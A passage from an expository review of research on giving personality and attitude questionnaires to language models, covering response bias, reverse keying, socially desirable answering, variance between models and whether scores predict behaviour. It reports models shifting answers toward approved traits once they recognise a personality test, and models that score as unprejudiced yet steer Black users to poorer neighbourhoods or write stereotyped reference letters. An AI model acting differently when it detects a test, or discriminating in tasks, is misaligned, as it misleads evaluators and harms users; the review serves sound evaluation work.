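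There is some evidence that models have similar profiles. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports average neuroticism scores of 1.96 for GPT-3.5-turbo, 1.98 for GPT-4o and 2.11 for GPT-5, compared with 3.04 for people. All three models come from one company, but the older English-language models that Pellert and colleagues tested also resembled one another.

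The absolute size of the bias is therefore a necessary check. On the 14 instruments that contain both kinds of item, the absolute bias averaged 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, and individual models ranged from 0.15 to 0.99. For the average person, it was 0.09. These averages combine instruments with different response scales, so they are more useful for comparing respondents than for measuring bias in points on a five-point scale.

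The gap looks larger than it is because the researchers calculated the human figure from answers averaged over the whole sample, so one person's lean towards agreement cancels another's lean towards disagreement. Compared with individual people, the proprietary models look less unusual. On the Big Five scales, their bias matched that of the median person for agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large for openness and extraversion, and fell in between for neuroticism. But this comparison makes the gap look smaller than it is, because random error inflates an individual person's apparent bias.

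The bias in the open-weight models is too large for similar characters to explain fully, but similar characters could account for much of the high bias share in the proprietary models. Their forward-reverse correlations were still positive but weaker, and Meyer and colleagues treat them as descriptive because ten models are too few for separate statistical tests.

The trait estimates are also evidence against a shared character across the whole panel. The models clustered near the midpoint on every trait, whereas models that had all learned to be kind and calm would cluster at high agreeableness and low neuroticism. A respondent who ignores the content would also land at the midpoint, since answering 4 to everything gives a trait estimate of exactly 3.

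The formula for b counts as bias anything that moves responses to both kinds of item in the same direction, including a sensible reaction to their content. A model might reject both "I like to go to parties" and a statement about avoiding crowds because it can do neither. The formula would record this as a negative response bias, although the model read both items correctly. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that many items presuppose a body or a will, but their equation has no term for this. The score would be no better as a measure of extraversion, but the problem would come from the items rather than from a habit of choosing one end of the scale.

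### Why one-sided scales look reliable

The same equation explains why some questionnaires appear very reliable when models answer them. After recoding, two items with the same keying share both the trait and the bias, so their covariance is σ²(θ) + σ²(b). For two items with opposite keying, it is σ²(θ) − σ²(b), because recoding reverses the sign of the bias in one of them.

If each item has a trait variance of 0.04, a bias variance of 0.36 and an error variance of 0.30, items with the same keying correlate at 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.57. After reverse-scoring, items with opposite keying correlate at −0.32 / 0.70 = −0.46. A scale of ten forward-keyed items then has an alpha of 0.93. If five of the ten are reverse-keyed and the respondents stay the same, there are 20 pairs with the same keying and 25 with opposite keying, so the average correlation and alpha are both zero. With any less trait variance,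 alpha would be negative.

Meyer and colleagues found this pattern. On instruments keyed entirely or almost entirely in one direction, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero and alpha was sometimes negative, reaching −0.52 on one task. Across all 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average item correlation at −0.95, compared with −0.41 among people. The researchers suggest that response bias may also contribute to the human decline, which psychologists usually attribute to reverse-keyed items being less valid.

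The figure of −0.95 follows from the equation whenever bias varies much more than trait between respondents, so it is not independent evidence that models lack traits. In practice, it means that a high alpha on a one-sided scale provides no information about the trait. The paper therefore calls for reassessing published reliability coefficients, including those of Serapio-García and colleagues. However, response bias is unlikely to explain the high alphas on that study's main questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO, because its scales are nearly balanced and a tendency to agree would hardly raise their alpha. The differences between the personas are a better explanation for GPT-4o's values of 0.95 and above.

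The paper also argues that behavioural tasks are no less prone to response bias than questionnaires. The equivalent of balanced keying in a task is to label the risky option "A" in some problems and "B" in others. A respondent who likes risk will switch letters to follow the risky option, while one who prefers the letter "B" will not. The paper has less evidence on tasks, which make up only three of its 29 instruments. In one of them, the position of the risky option also depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. People often avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose, and a model that did the same would appear to have a position bias in this task.

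### Checks on prompting, negation and model size

The researchers tested whether the link between keying and item consistency depended on how they asked the questions. They varied whether earlier items stayed visible, whether they had the model generate an answer or read the probabilities it gave each option, and whether the answer scale ran in its usual direction or in reverse. They also gave the models real people's answer histories and recorded what the models would answer next. Under all ten conditions, the correlation across instruments stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. They ran these variations only on the open-weight models.

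Negation could also have caused the models' inconsistency, since reverse-keyed items often contain words such as "not", which models handle unreliably. When the team left out the reverse-keyed IPIP-NEO items with negations, the forward-reverse correlations changed by −0.03 to +0.08. The inconsistency therefore extends to reverse-keyed items without negations.

The absolute bias of the open-weight models fell slightly as parameter count rose, but none of the correlations (−0.14 to −0.25) were statistically significant. The proprietary models had significantly less bias than the open-weight ones on agreeableness and neuroticism. The paper attributes this to greater capability, but proprietary models also differ in their training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

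Reversing the answer scale for every item did not separate trait from response bias, because it leaves the balance between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items unchanged. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale for only half of the items, which might work without rewording any items, but they have not tested this.

### A lean in either direction

The best-known response bias in people is acquiescence, the tendency to agree. Meyer and colleagues found that some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. They argue that this rules out acquiescence or a general eagerness to please as the common cause, since either should push all models the same way. Individual models may still tend to agree. The biases were fairly stable within one questionnaire but less so across questionnaires and tasks, so a correction calculated from a personality test may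 not work for a lottery task.

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for acquiescence by rewording 176 survey questions to invite agreement, with phrases such as "Wouldn't you agree that...". The nine models they tested, from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, showed no consistent human-like pattern. The models also changed their answers when questions contained typing errors, which people tend to ignore.

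Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test with five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. The models classified legal texts in response to questions worded in five ways. In the neutral wording, they chose whether a clause was "Valid" or "Void". The other wordings were "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree...?" and "Do you disagree...?". Braun concludes that the models lean towards "no" in English, regardless of whether "no" means agreement or disagreement, but found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

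Braun's counts do not support this conclusion well. The analysis compares the number of "no" answers with how often the model chose the second option, such as "Void", in the neutral version. But a "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means "Valid", so "no" answers should be compared with the first option. All five models answered "no" less often than they chose the first option in the neutral version.

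The "agree" and "disagree" versions can instead serve as a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item. A consistent respondent says "yes" to exactly one of them, so "yes" should make up half of the answers to the pair. In Braun's English data, it made up 60 to 65% for four models, a lean towards "yes" by this measure, and 49% for GPT-4o, which is almost no lean. The models said "no" more often to the plain yes/no question than their answers to the neutral version would suggest, but a preference for the first option could produce the same difference, because the neutral version always listed the option equivalent to "yes" first.

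Questions with known answers measure response bias more cleanly. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models whether conclusions follow from statements containing words such as "probably" and "might". They subtracted each model's accuracy on questions where "no" is correct from its accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct. A model that always says "yes" scores +1, and one that always says "no" scores −1.

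The results ranged from +0.84 for the smallest Qwen 3 model to −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model. Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no". Two recent models from the same developer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (+0.10) and Claude Opus 4.7 (−0.25), leaned in opposite directions. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the figures describe direct answers. The results support Meyer and colleagues' finding that the direction of the bias depends on the model, and they do so with questions unrelated to personality.

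### Socially desirable answers

Balanced keying does not remove social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the concept to work by Edwards in the 1950s, which found that people tend to accept desirable statements about themselves and reject undesirable ones.

Someone who wants to appear agreeable will agree with "Sympathize with others' feelings" and disagree with "Insult people". If this raises the forward-keyed mean from 4.0 to 4.6 and lowers the reverse-keyed mean from 2.0 to 1.4, the trait estimate rises from 4.0 to 4.6 and the bias estimate stays at 0. Meyer and colleagues point out that their equation counts this distortion entirely as trait. The 10 to 19% non-bias variance they report may therefore include differences in how strongly models favour approved answers.

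Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, measured this distortion in models from 2022 to 2024. They gave the models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, each in a new conversation. When the batch size rose from 1 to 20 questions, GPT-4's scores rose from 3.64 to 4.41 for agreeableness and from 3.25 to 4.20 for conscientiousness, and fell from 2.87 to 2.02 for neuroticism. GPT-4's average shift across the five traits was 1.20 human standard deviations. When the batch size rose from 1 to 10 questions, Llama 3 shifted by 0.98 standard deviations, Claude 3 Opus by 0.62 and Llama 2 by 0.18.

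Salecha and colleagues suggest that the models shift their answers once they can recognise a personality test. Given five of the questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. A larger batch also lets a model fit its later answers to earlier ones, which could make a profile more extreme without any recognition. But earlier answers can't explain why GPT-4's scores moved in the desirable direction when the researchers gave it one question at a time and told it that it was taking a personality survey. The shift was about as large as with five questions at once.

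GPT-4 also answered one version of the questionnaire with only forward-keyed items and another with only reverse-keyed items. Its scores shifted by an average of 0.76 points on the first and 0.37 on the second. A growing tendency to agree would increase the shift on the first version and reduce it by the same amount on the second, so the average of the two, about 0.57 points, is a rough estimate of the effect of desirability alone. The estimate is rough because the reverse-keyed items contained negations, which may have weakened the effect independently of any tendency to agree.

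Meyer and colleagues' finding that trait estimates cluster near the midpoint may also depend on the batch effect. In their main analysis, they presented each item in a separate conversation, the condition in which Salecha and colleagues' GPT-4 scores were closest to the midpoint, between 2.87 and 3.64. If the same models had seen the whole questionnaire at once, they might have looked more agreeable and less neurotic, and balanced keying would not have removed that shift.

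Removing socially desirable responding requires a different kind of control, such as a forced-choice test with equally desirable statements. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* tested this with nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 characters with known Big Five levels and answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. The same 60 statements appeared either one at a time, with a seven-point rating scale, or as 30 forced-choice pairs. The two statements in a pair described different traits, and their desirability ratings differed by at most 0.18 on a nine-point scale.

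With single ratings, the instruction to impress moved the scores in the desirable direction for every model on every trait. All 45 shifts were statistically significant, compared with only 4 when the models answered matched pairs. The pairs were somewhat worse at recovering the characters' intended trait levels, although most of the correlations stayed at 0.50 or higher. This may be partly because there were only 30 answers to score instead of 60. Matched pairs reduce the effect of an explicit instruction to look good, but the experiment did not test whether they also correct the shift that models make without being told to.

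## Whether test scores tell one model from another

Response bias and socially approved answers can make models look more different, or more alike, than they are. Researchers who compare models therefore need to know how much of the variation in scores comes from the models themselves. Zierahn and colleagues measured this for the Big Five in 244 models from 49 families and found almost no variation between models. A study of how models rate words, published a few months earlier, found stable, model-specific differences.

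### Items that apply to a model

Before testing any models, Zierahn and colleagues assessed the content validity of five Big Five questionnaires to find the best one to administer. Researchers judge content validity from the items rather than the answers, usually by asking experts whether each item is relevant to the trait and suits the intended respondents, and whether the items together cover the trait. The original items, written for people, did not have sufficient content validity, but items adapted for language models could.

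An earlier position paper by the same team, *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), suggests why. It gives "I am the life of the party" and "I leave my belongings around" as examples of items that do not apply to models. A model's answer to such an item can only be a metaphor or a guess about what a person would say. An adapted item could cover whether the model leaves parts of a task unfinished, which a model can do and a user can check. However, people's published scores come from the original wording, so they do not provide a standard of comparison for adapted items.

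Many models also fail to answer such items. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models 157 items from seven questionnaires, in Chinese and English, and allowed up to five attempts per item. On the Big Five questionnaire, the models gave no usable answer to 27% of the emotional stability items, 25% of the extraversion items and 22% of the conscientiousness items. The rate was below 3.4% for scales on group dominance, sadistic impulses and moral disengagement (excusing one's own wrongdoing). Some of the missing answers are refusals or formatting errors, so these rates do not measure only whether the items apply to models.

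Unanswered items also affect comparisons between models, because two models' scores on the same trait can come from different items. Shao and colleagues averaged whichever items a model had answered, and DeepSeek-V3.2 left 38% of all items unanswered, compared with 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

### What 3% means for a ranking

When Zierahn and colleagues gave the best questionnaire to all 244 models, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. They conclude that Big Five inventories do not capture meaningful differences between language models.

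How well the scores rank models depends on what makes up the other 97% of the variance. If all of it is chance error in a single score, reliability is 0.03. A researcher who tested every model twice would then get two rankings that agree on the order of a given pair about 51% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Averaging many tests can make such a ranking reliable. With tests treated as items and a mean correlation of 0.03 between them, the formula for standardised alpha gives the average of 76 tests a reliability of 0.70. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that averaging reduces variation from the choice of items, equivalent prompts and repetition, but not the effects of choices that the researcher holds fixed, such as the temperature or the scoring method. Even a reliable ranking might reflect only trivial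 differences between models. If all the scores together had a standard deviation of 1 point, the models' true levels would have a standard deviation of 0.17 points, and two models picked at random would typically differ by about 0.2 points.

But the other 97% may also contain variation that doesn't affect the models' ranking. If every model scores higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, that difference adds to the total variance and lowers the share due to differences between models, without making any model harder to rank.

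In *Stable Personas*, observers rated the characters that models played. The choice of model accounted for only 2.6% of the variance in the ratings, because the assigned persona accounted for 89.5%. But the models still differed widely when given the same personas of moderate intensity. Claude's average rating for these was 10.0, compared with 18.0 for DeepSeek and 18.6 for GPT 5.1.

Justifying a ranking of the models therefore requires comparing the spread of their average scores with the uncertainty in each average, because the models' share of the variance is not enough on its own.

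### Four dimensions in one

Zierahn and colleagues also found that the answers did not reproduce the five-factor structure. Four of the five dimensions merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92 among them. Two scores that correlate at 0.92 share about 85% of their variance, so five scores contain little more information than two.

These correlations also help show whether the 97% is random error. Random error weakens correlations, so scores made up almost entirely of independent random error could not correlate at 0.92. If 0.92 is the correlation between the scores themselves, much of the 97% must be something else. But it may be the correlation between the underlying factors, which factor analysis estimates with random error removed. In that case, it doesn't show how much of the 97% is random error.

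Instruction tuning may help to explain the merger. The researchers compared base models with their instruction-tuned variants, and the results suggested that tuning systematically moves scores towards socially desirable traits. In a sample that contains both kinds of model, the tuned ones will then tend to score higher on every desirable trait, so the traits will correlate even if they are unrelated among the tuned models.

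The difference between base and tuned models can't easily explain the whole correlation. With equal numbers of base and tuned models and no correlation within either group, a correlation of 0.92 would require the two groups to be nearly seven within-group standard deviations apart on each trait. That is plausible only if the models within each group hardly differ. Otherwise, something else must also make the four scores rise and fall together, such as response bias or differences in how strongly developers trained their models towards approved answers.

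### Similar models or a poor instrument

A low share of variance between models can mean that the models are alike rather than that the test is bad. *LLMs Aren't Human* notes that developers widely use shared safety constraints and system instructions, which may make models' tendencies uniform. It cites many studies in which models score high on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. If the models really are that similar, a good questionnaire should give them similar scores.

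The questionnaire could also be missing real differences, because a scale can't separate models well when most of them score near its desirable end. The merged dimensions are more direct evidence of a problem with the questionnaire, since it was supposed to distinguish five traits and distinguished about two. That is a reason not to read the scores as a Big Five profile, but it doesn't show that the models differ in ways the questionnaire missed.

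The share of variance that comes from differences between models depends on what the models are asked to do. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), differences between six models accounted for 4% of the variance in ratings of relatedness but 49% of the variance in recognition accuracy. With only six models, both figures are imprecise. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), where models from several providers scored the same texts, systematic differences between providers accounted for 33.4% of the variance. Neither study measured personality, so models could still be alike in agreeableness.

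Shao and colleagues' results are more relevant to the question because they come from questionnaires. The nine models shared the familiar desirable profile, but their scores differed significantly on 19 of 20 dimensions. The researchers then trained classifiers to identify the model from its answers. Each model had completed the questionnaires five times in each language, and the researchers tested each classifier on a run left out of its training data. The classifiers were 81 to 83% accurate, compared with 11% for guessing. A classifier trained on the English answers and tested on the Chinese ones was still up to 78% accurate.

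This is good evidence that each model has a stable, recognizable pattern of answers. It is weaker evidence for traits, because a classifier can use any regularity, including a habit of choosing 4 where another model chooses 5. The classifier was also given all 157 separate answers, not just a few trait scores. Because the significance tests compare differences between models with the small variation between repeated runs, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

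Models can also be told apart by their writing, but differences in wording and content need not reflect a disposition that a personality test could measure. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that named the source of a text with 97.1% accuracy among five chatbots from 2024. Shuffling the words in each response barely reduced its accuracy, so word choice carries much of the signal. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the texts, so the content differed too.

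### Ten models and 107,083 words

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for differences between models in how they rate words, rather than in their answers to a personality questionnaire. Ten open-weight, instruction-tuned models with 14 to 235 billion parameters rated 107,083 English words on 14 dimensions, including arousal (how exciting a word is), valence (how positive or negative it is), humour, association with men or women, and how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each of five senses. Each model rated every word five times on every dimension at temperature 1, which produced 74.9 million usable ratings.

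Because every model rated every word, the researchers could use a crossed variance decomposition. It splits the rating of word i by model j on occasion k into an overall average and four other parts:

yᵢⱼₖ = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

The word effect τ is the judgement that the models share, although Kriegmair and Wulff call it "Trait". The model offset β is a model's tendency to rate all words higher or lower. The interaction ι is how far a model departs from the others on a particular word after its offset is removed. The noise ε is what changes when the same model rates the same word again.

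Suppose two models rate how exciting two words are on a nine-point scale, and that these are their averages over many repetitions:

| | "Storm" | "Pillow" | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Model B | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Word's average | 7 | 3 | 5 |

The overall average is 5. "Storm" has a word effect of +2, and model A has an offset of +0.5, so model A would rate "storm" at 7.5 if there were no interaction. Its actual average is 8, which leaves an interaction of +0.5. For "pillow", the prediction is 3.5 and the interaction is −0.5. Repeating the ratings separates the interaction from noise, because only the noise changes from one occasion to the next.

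On average across the dimensions, shared judgement accounted for 32.1% of the variance and the interaction for 16.9%. Offsets and noise made up the remaining 51%. The interaction was smallest for valence, at 4.8%, so the models largely agreed on which words are positive and which are negative. It was 22.6% for arousal and 34.0% for gender association.

To check whether chance could produce these figures, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated data 100 times for each dimension, with the same word effects, offsets and noise but no interaction. The estimated interaction in the simulated data never exceeded 0.033%.

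The simulation rules out chance, but not every kind of response bias. The equation removes only a bias that moves all of a model's ratings by the same amount. Some respondents prefer the ends of a scale, which stretches their ratings away from the middle, and the equation counts this stretching as interaction. The interaction in the table is of this kind, because model A's two ratings are 5 points apart and model B's only 3. Stretching is unlikely to explain the whole result. To produce 16.9% next to a shared component of 32.1%, the stretch factors would need a standard deviation of about 0.7 around an average of 1, so some models would barely distinguish between words.

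Misreading a scale could matter more. The arousal prompt ran from 1 for "excited" to 9 for "calm", although a higher number usually means more of the quality being rated. If one of the ten models had reversed the scale, the interaction would be more than half as large as the shared component, even if all ten agreed perfectly about the words. The high figure for arousal may partly reflect such errors.

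### Predicting one dimension from the others

An interaction on a single dimension could be a collection of unrelated quirks. Kriegmair and Wulff therefore tested whether each model's departures from the others formed a pattern across dimensions. For each model, they used ridge regression, which suits overlapping predictors, to predict its interaction values on one dimension from its values on the other 13. They checked the predictions on words that the regression had not used. They then tried to predict the same values from the other models' interaction values on the same 13 dimensions.

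A model's own departures were better predictors than other models' departures. On average, they explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance, depending on the model. With raw ratings, which still include the shared judgements and offsets, the ratio was only 1.16 to 1.49. So if a model rates "storm" as unusually exciting, its other unusual ratings of "storm" help to predict this more than another model's unusual ratings do.

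These ratios do not show how accurate the predictions were. A ratio of 3 could mean 30% of the variance against 10%, or 3% against 1%. The pattern could also come partly from how models understand words. A model that takes "mole" to mean the animal, when the others take it to mean a spy, will differ from them on touch, humour and several other dimensions at once. That difference between models is stable, but it comes from interpretation and has little to do with temperament.

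### Why a broad score can miss a stable difference

The 3% and the 16.9% describe different parts of the variation. A trait score is an average over many items, so the difference between two models' scores corresponds to the offset β, and the interaction mostly averages out. If the departures on individual items are independent, averaging over n items divides their variance by n. On a 60-item scale, an interaction that made up 16.9% of the variance in single answers would add less than 0.3% of that variance to the variance of the average.

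Suppose one model checks its calculations carefully but ignores formatting instructions, while another follows every formatting instruction but rarely checks its calculations. Both might score 3.5 on conscientiousness, and both would score 3.5 again next week. The questionnaire would not show this difference, although a user who needs an accurate budget would notice it immediately. A narrower scale, such as one about checking calculations, would show it because every item would favour the first model.

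This also explains how Shao and colleagues could recognise models from 157 answers when a Big Five score barely separates them. Averaging answers into a trait score removes the pattern in the individual answers.

Kriegmair and Wulff's word ratings support narrower claims than trait claims, such as that a particular model associates certain words with men more strongly than other models do. A claim that one model is more conscientious than another implies a difference that holds across many situations, but the ratings show an interaction, meaning that the difference between models changes with the item.

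### What the word ratings leave untested

Kriegmair and Wulff's dimensions do not support their claim that rating so many words reveals how a model would evaluate virtually any situation. For the morality dimension, the model rates whether a word relates to morality or rules, so "theft" and "honesty" could both score high, and the rating would not show which the model approves of. For two other dimensions, the model estimates the age or school grade at which people learn a word, which is a fact about people.

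Each dimension also had only one prompt, except valence, which combined a positivity rating with a negativity rating. Repeating a prompt five times measures chance variation, but a reworded task or a reversed scale might change which words a model rates unusually. None of the ten models was proprietary, and ten are too few to estimate precisely how much model offsets vary.

It is also unclear, as Kriegmair and Wulff themselves note, whether the pattern survives in a realistic task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that it does. They had five models choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has "better vibes", either with no other task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For 77% of the combinations of country and question, the country's rank differed significantly between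 at least two of these contexts.

Some of the shifts were common to all five models. For example, all five favoured countries of the Global South most when writing a video script. A shared shift does not change the differences between models, but the models were not equally sensitive to context. Of 60 comparisons between two contexts, 15 were significant for Llama-3.1-8B and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A difference between two models in one task may therefore shrink or reverse in another.

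Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether the differences predict behaviour. A model that rates "lottery" as unusually exciting might be more likely than other models to recommend a gamble, or it might give the same financial advice as the rest. They collected no decisions to compare with the ratings.

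## Whether test scores predict what models do

To test criterion validity, researchers have to compare scores with behaviour outside the test. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (final version March 2026), Jung, Lutz, Sen and Strohmaier gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then ordinary tasks in which those attitudes could show, such as writing reference letters. The models' answers to the questionnaires were moderately consistent, but their scores did not predict how they behaved on the tasks.

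### How consistent the answers were

The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory has 22 items, some openly hostile ("Women are too easily offended") and some patronising ("Women should be cherished and protected by men"). The Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale has eight items about Black people in American society. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items and gives separate scores for care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. The models ranged from a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered every item five times at its default temperature, with each item in a separate prompt.

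Jung and colleagues treated each model as an individual and measured reliability as the share of answers that stayed the same when they changed the questionnaire. In one version they reworded the items, using drafts from GPT-5 that two researchers corrected. In another they reversed the order of the answer options, and in a third they only replaced the colon in "Your answer:" with a question mark. The shares of unchanged answers, averaged over the 17 models, were as follows.

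| Change | Sexism | Racism | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | 57% | 62% | 63% |
| Reversed answer options | 65% | 62% | 58% |
| Different punctuation | 92% | 89% | 88% |

The first two rows are nearly the same, yet the researchers call the models' reliability acceptable for rewording and low for option order. They judged rewording against a sample of 144 Americans who answered both versions, and most models changed their answers about as often as people did. For option order, they expected almost no changes because earlier research found that it has little effect on people. But people's average scores can stay the same even if some individual answers change, so a human sample would have been a fairer standard here too. Some models fail by any standard. The smallest Gemma model kept all its answers on the racism scale when the punctuation changed and none when the options were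 reversed, as if it had chosen by position.

The scores also related to one another roughly as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a rank correlation of 0.47). Models that valued authority more tended to score higher on patronising sexism (0.43), and those that valued fairness more tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). The researchers count this as evidence of validity, but it is weak because none of the three correlations is statistically significant. With 17 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.49 in either direction to be significant in the usual two-sided test. Response bias may also have contributed to the correlation between authority and patronising sexism, because all the morality items and 8 of the 11 items on patronising sexism are forward-keyed, but it can't explain the negative correlation.

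### Letters, neighbourhoods and advice

To measure sexist behaviour, the researchers had each model write 48 reference letters, half for a woman called Kelly and half for a man called Joseph, with the same ages and occupations. They counted words in five categories. Three are stereotypically male, such as words for ability ("talent", "skill"), and two are stereotypically female, such as words for warmth ("caring", "friendly"). For each male category they calculated

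odds ratio = odds of a category word in men's letters / odds of a category word in women's letters

and for each female category they inverted the ratio. A value above 1 therefore means that the letters follow the stereotype, and a model's sexism score is the average of the five ratios.

In the housing task, the model picked five neighbourhoods from a list of 20 for users who asked where to move and differed only in describing themselves as Black or white. The racism score is how much the neighbourhoods recommended to white and Black users differed on an index of income, rent, unemployment and similar census data. For morality, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice upheld the moral foundation in question.

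If the questionnaires were valid, they would rank the models in roughly the same order as the tasks. For sexism and racism, the rank correlations were negative, ranging from weak to strong, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to behave with more prejudice. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score, but its letters for women contained many words about warmth. For the moral foundations, the correlations were negative or weakly positive.

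Random error weakens correlations, but it would not turn a real positive link into a strong negative one. The models' behaviour was also fairly stable. Comparing the spread between runs with the spread between models gives an estimated reliability of about 0.83 for the average letter score and 0.99 for the average housing score.

The letter task also raises doubts, because its printed list of warmth words includes "him" and "her" but not "his". Since "her" is the counterpart of both "him" and "his", letters about women will contain more of the listed words even when their content is the same. Suppose two 300-word letters, one about a man and one about a woman, differ only in their pronouns. Each contains 10 ordinary warmth words, and the man's letter uses "him" 3 times and "his" 10 times, all of which become "her" in the woman's. The count is then 13 for the man and 23 for the woman, which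 gives an odds ratio of 1.83 for warmth and an average of 1.17 over the five categories if the other four ratios are 1. This may partly explain why all the models scored above 1, and differences in pronoun use may have affected their ranking.

In the housing task, a model can steer people by race only if it knows which neighbourhoods are wealthy. The smallest Gemma model showed almost no racial difference (0.01), while the difference for the Qwen 2.5 models rose steadily from 0.86 at 7 billion parameters to 3.21 at 72 billion. Larger models probably know more about both American cities and which questionnaire answers people approve of. Model size could therefore produce the negative correlation without any link between the attitude and the behaviour. Even then, the questionnaire would be a poor safety check, because the models that disadvantage Black users most would get the best scores.

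Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about women or Black people trigger a model's safety training, but a request for a reference letter does not. This fits *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reports that models can pass explicit tests of social bias and still show bias in a word association test.

### Broad traits and single acts

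Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) reported a similar gap for personality in *The Personality Illusion*. They gave models a Big Five questionnaire and, in separate conversations, tasks on risk-taking, sycophancy (giving way to someone else's opinion), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. The models' personality profiles were coherent but did not predict their choices. On risk-taking, the links between traits and choices matched those found in people only about as often as expected by chance. Agreement was most consistent on honesty, especially in larger models.

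In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) questioned whether their earlier test was fair. They point out that even in people, broad traits predict specific behaviours only weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. A model whose conscientiousness score barely predicts its behaviour on one task may therefore be no less consistent than a person.

According to the correspondence principle in psychology, a measure predicts best when it is as general or as specific as what it predicts. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing* (2025) illustrates this with a study in which people judged a case of workplace discrimination over a Black employee's hair. Participants' attitudes towards Afrocentric hair predicted their responses better than their general attitudes towards Black people did.

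The principle leaves researchers two options. They can keep the broad trait and average over many different behaviours, or they can ask about the one behaviour they want to predict. The benefit of averaging is easy to calculate. If a trait correlates at r with each of k behaviours, and the behaviours correlate at c with one another, the trait's correlation with their average is

r √k / √(1 + (k − 1) c)

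With r = 0.20, c = 0.10 and 20 behaviours, this gives a correlation of 0.53. A trait that predicts any single act poorly can therefore still predict a general pattern well. Four tasks are too few to benefit much from averaging, and 200 housing prompts do not count as 200 different behaviours because they all elicit the same kind of recommendation.

The reply is convincing for correlations near zero, but it does not explain the negative ones for sexism and racism, because a weak link between test scores and behavior in people would lead us to expect a weak positive link in models.

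Another objection to classic behavioural tasks is that they involve several traits at once. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), who raise this objection in *ActTraitBench*, wrote short scenarios about narrow aspects of the Big Five, such as sociability or trust, and tested them on people first. They kept 11 scenarios in which people's decisions correlated with their own questionnaire answers, at 0.21 to 0.54. Because they revised or dropped scenarios until the correlations were significant, these figures would probably be lower in a new sample.

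Yang and colleagues then measured the average squared difference between questionnaire and decision scores on a five-point scale. The square root of this average gives a typical gap, which was about 0.67 points for people. For the Qwen3 models it was 0.48 at 8 billion parameters, 0.92 at 32 billion and 1.24 at 235 billion, so the decisions of larger models in this family matched their self-descriptions less closely. The smallest model had a gap of 0.43, but Yang and colleagues warn against reading this as consistency, because nearly all its scores were close to the midpoint. The measure compares levels rather than rankings, so a small gap does not show that a test can predict which model will act in a certain way.

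### Items about one specific behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues asked about specific behaviours. They based their items on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that people act on their intentions, and that an intention depends on the person's attitude to the behaviour, the social pressure they feel (the "subjective norm"), and how much control they think they have. Each item names a particular action in a particular context, for instance "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". A Big Five item is more like "I see myself as someone who is cautious". In human studies, intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

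The 11 models included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and several open-weight models. They completed versions of the four tasks in the earlier study:

- For risk-taking, the model decided how many cards to turn over in a game where some cards carry a penalty.
- For sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, saw a conflicting opinion and answered again. The measure was how often it switched.
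- For honesty, it answered factual questions, rated its confidence and later rated it again.
- For implicit bias, it sorted words in a text version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures stereotyped associations.

Each questionnaire covered one of two policies for the task, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game. The researchers ran both policies under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, which gave 54 observations per model and task. For each model, they correlated how strongly its answers endorsed a policy with how closely its behaviour followed that policy. They never prompted the model to act in line with its answers.

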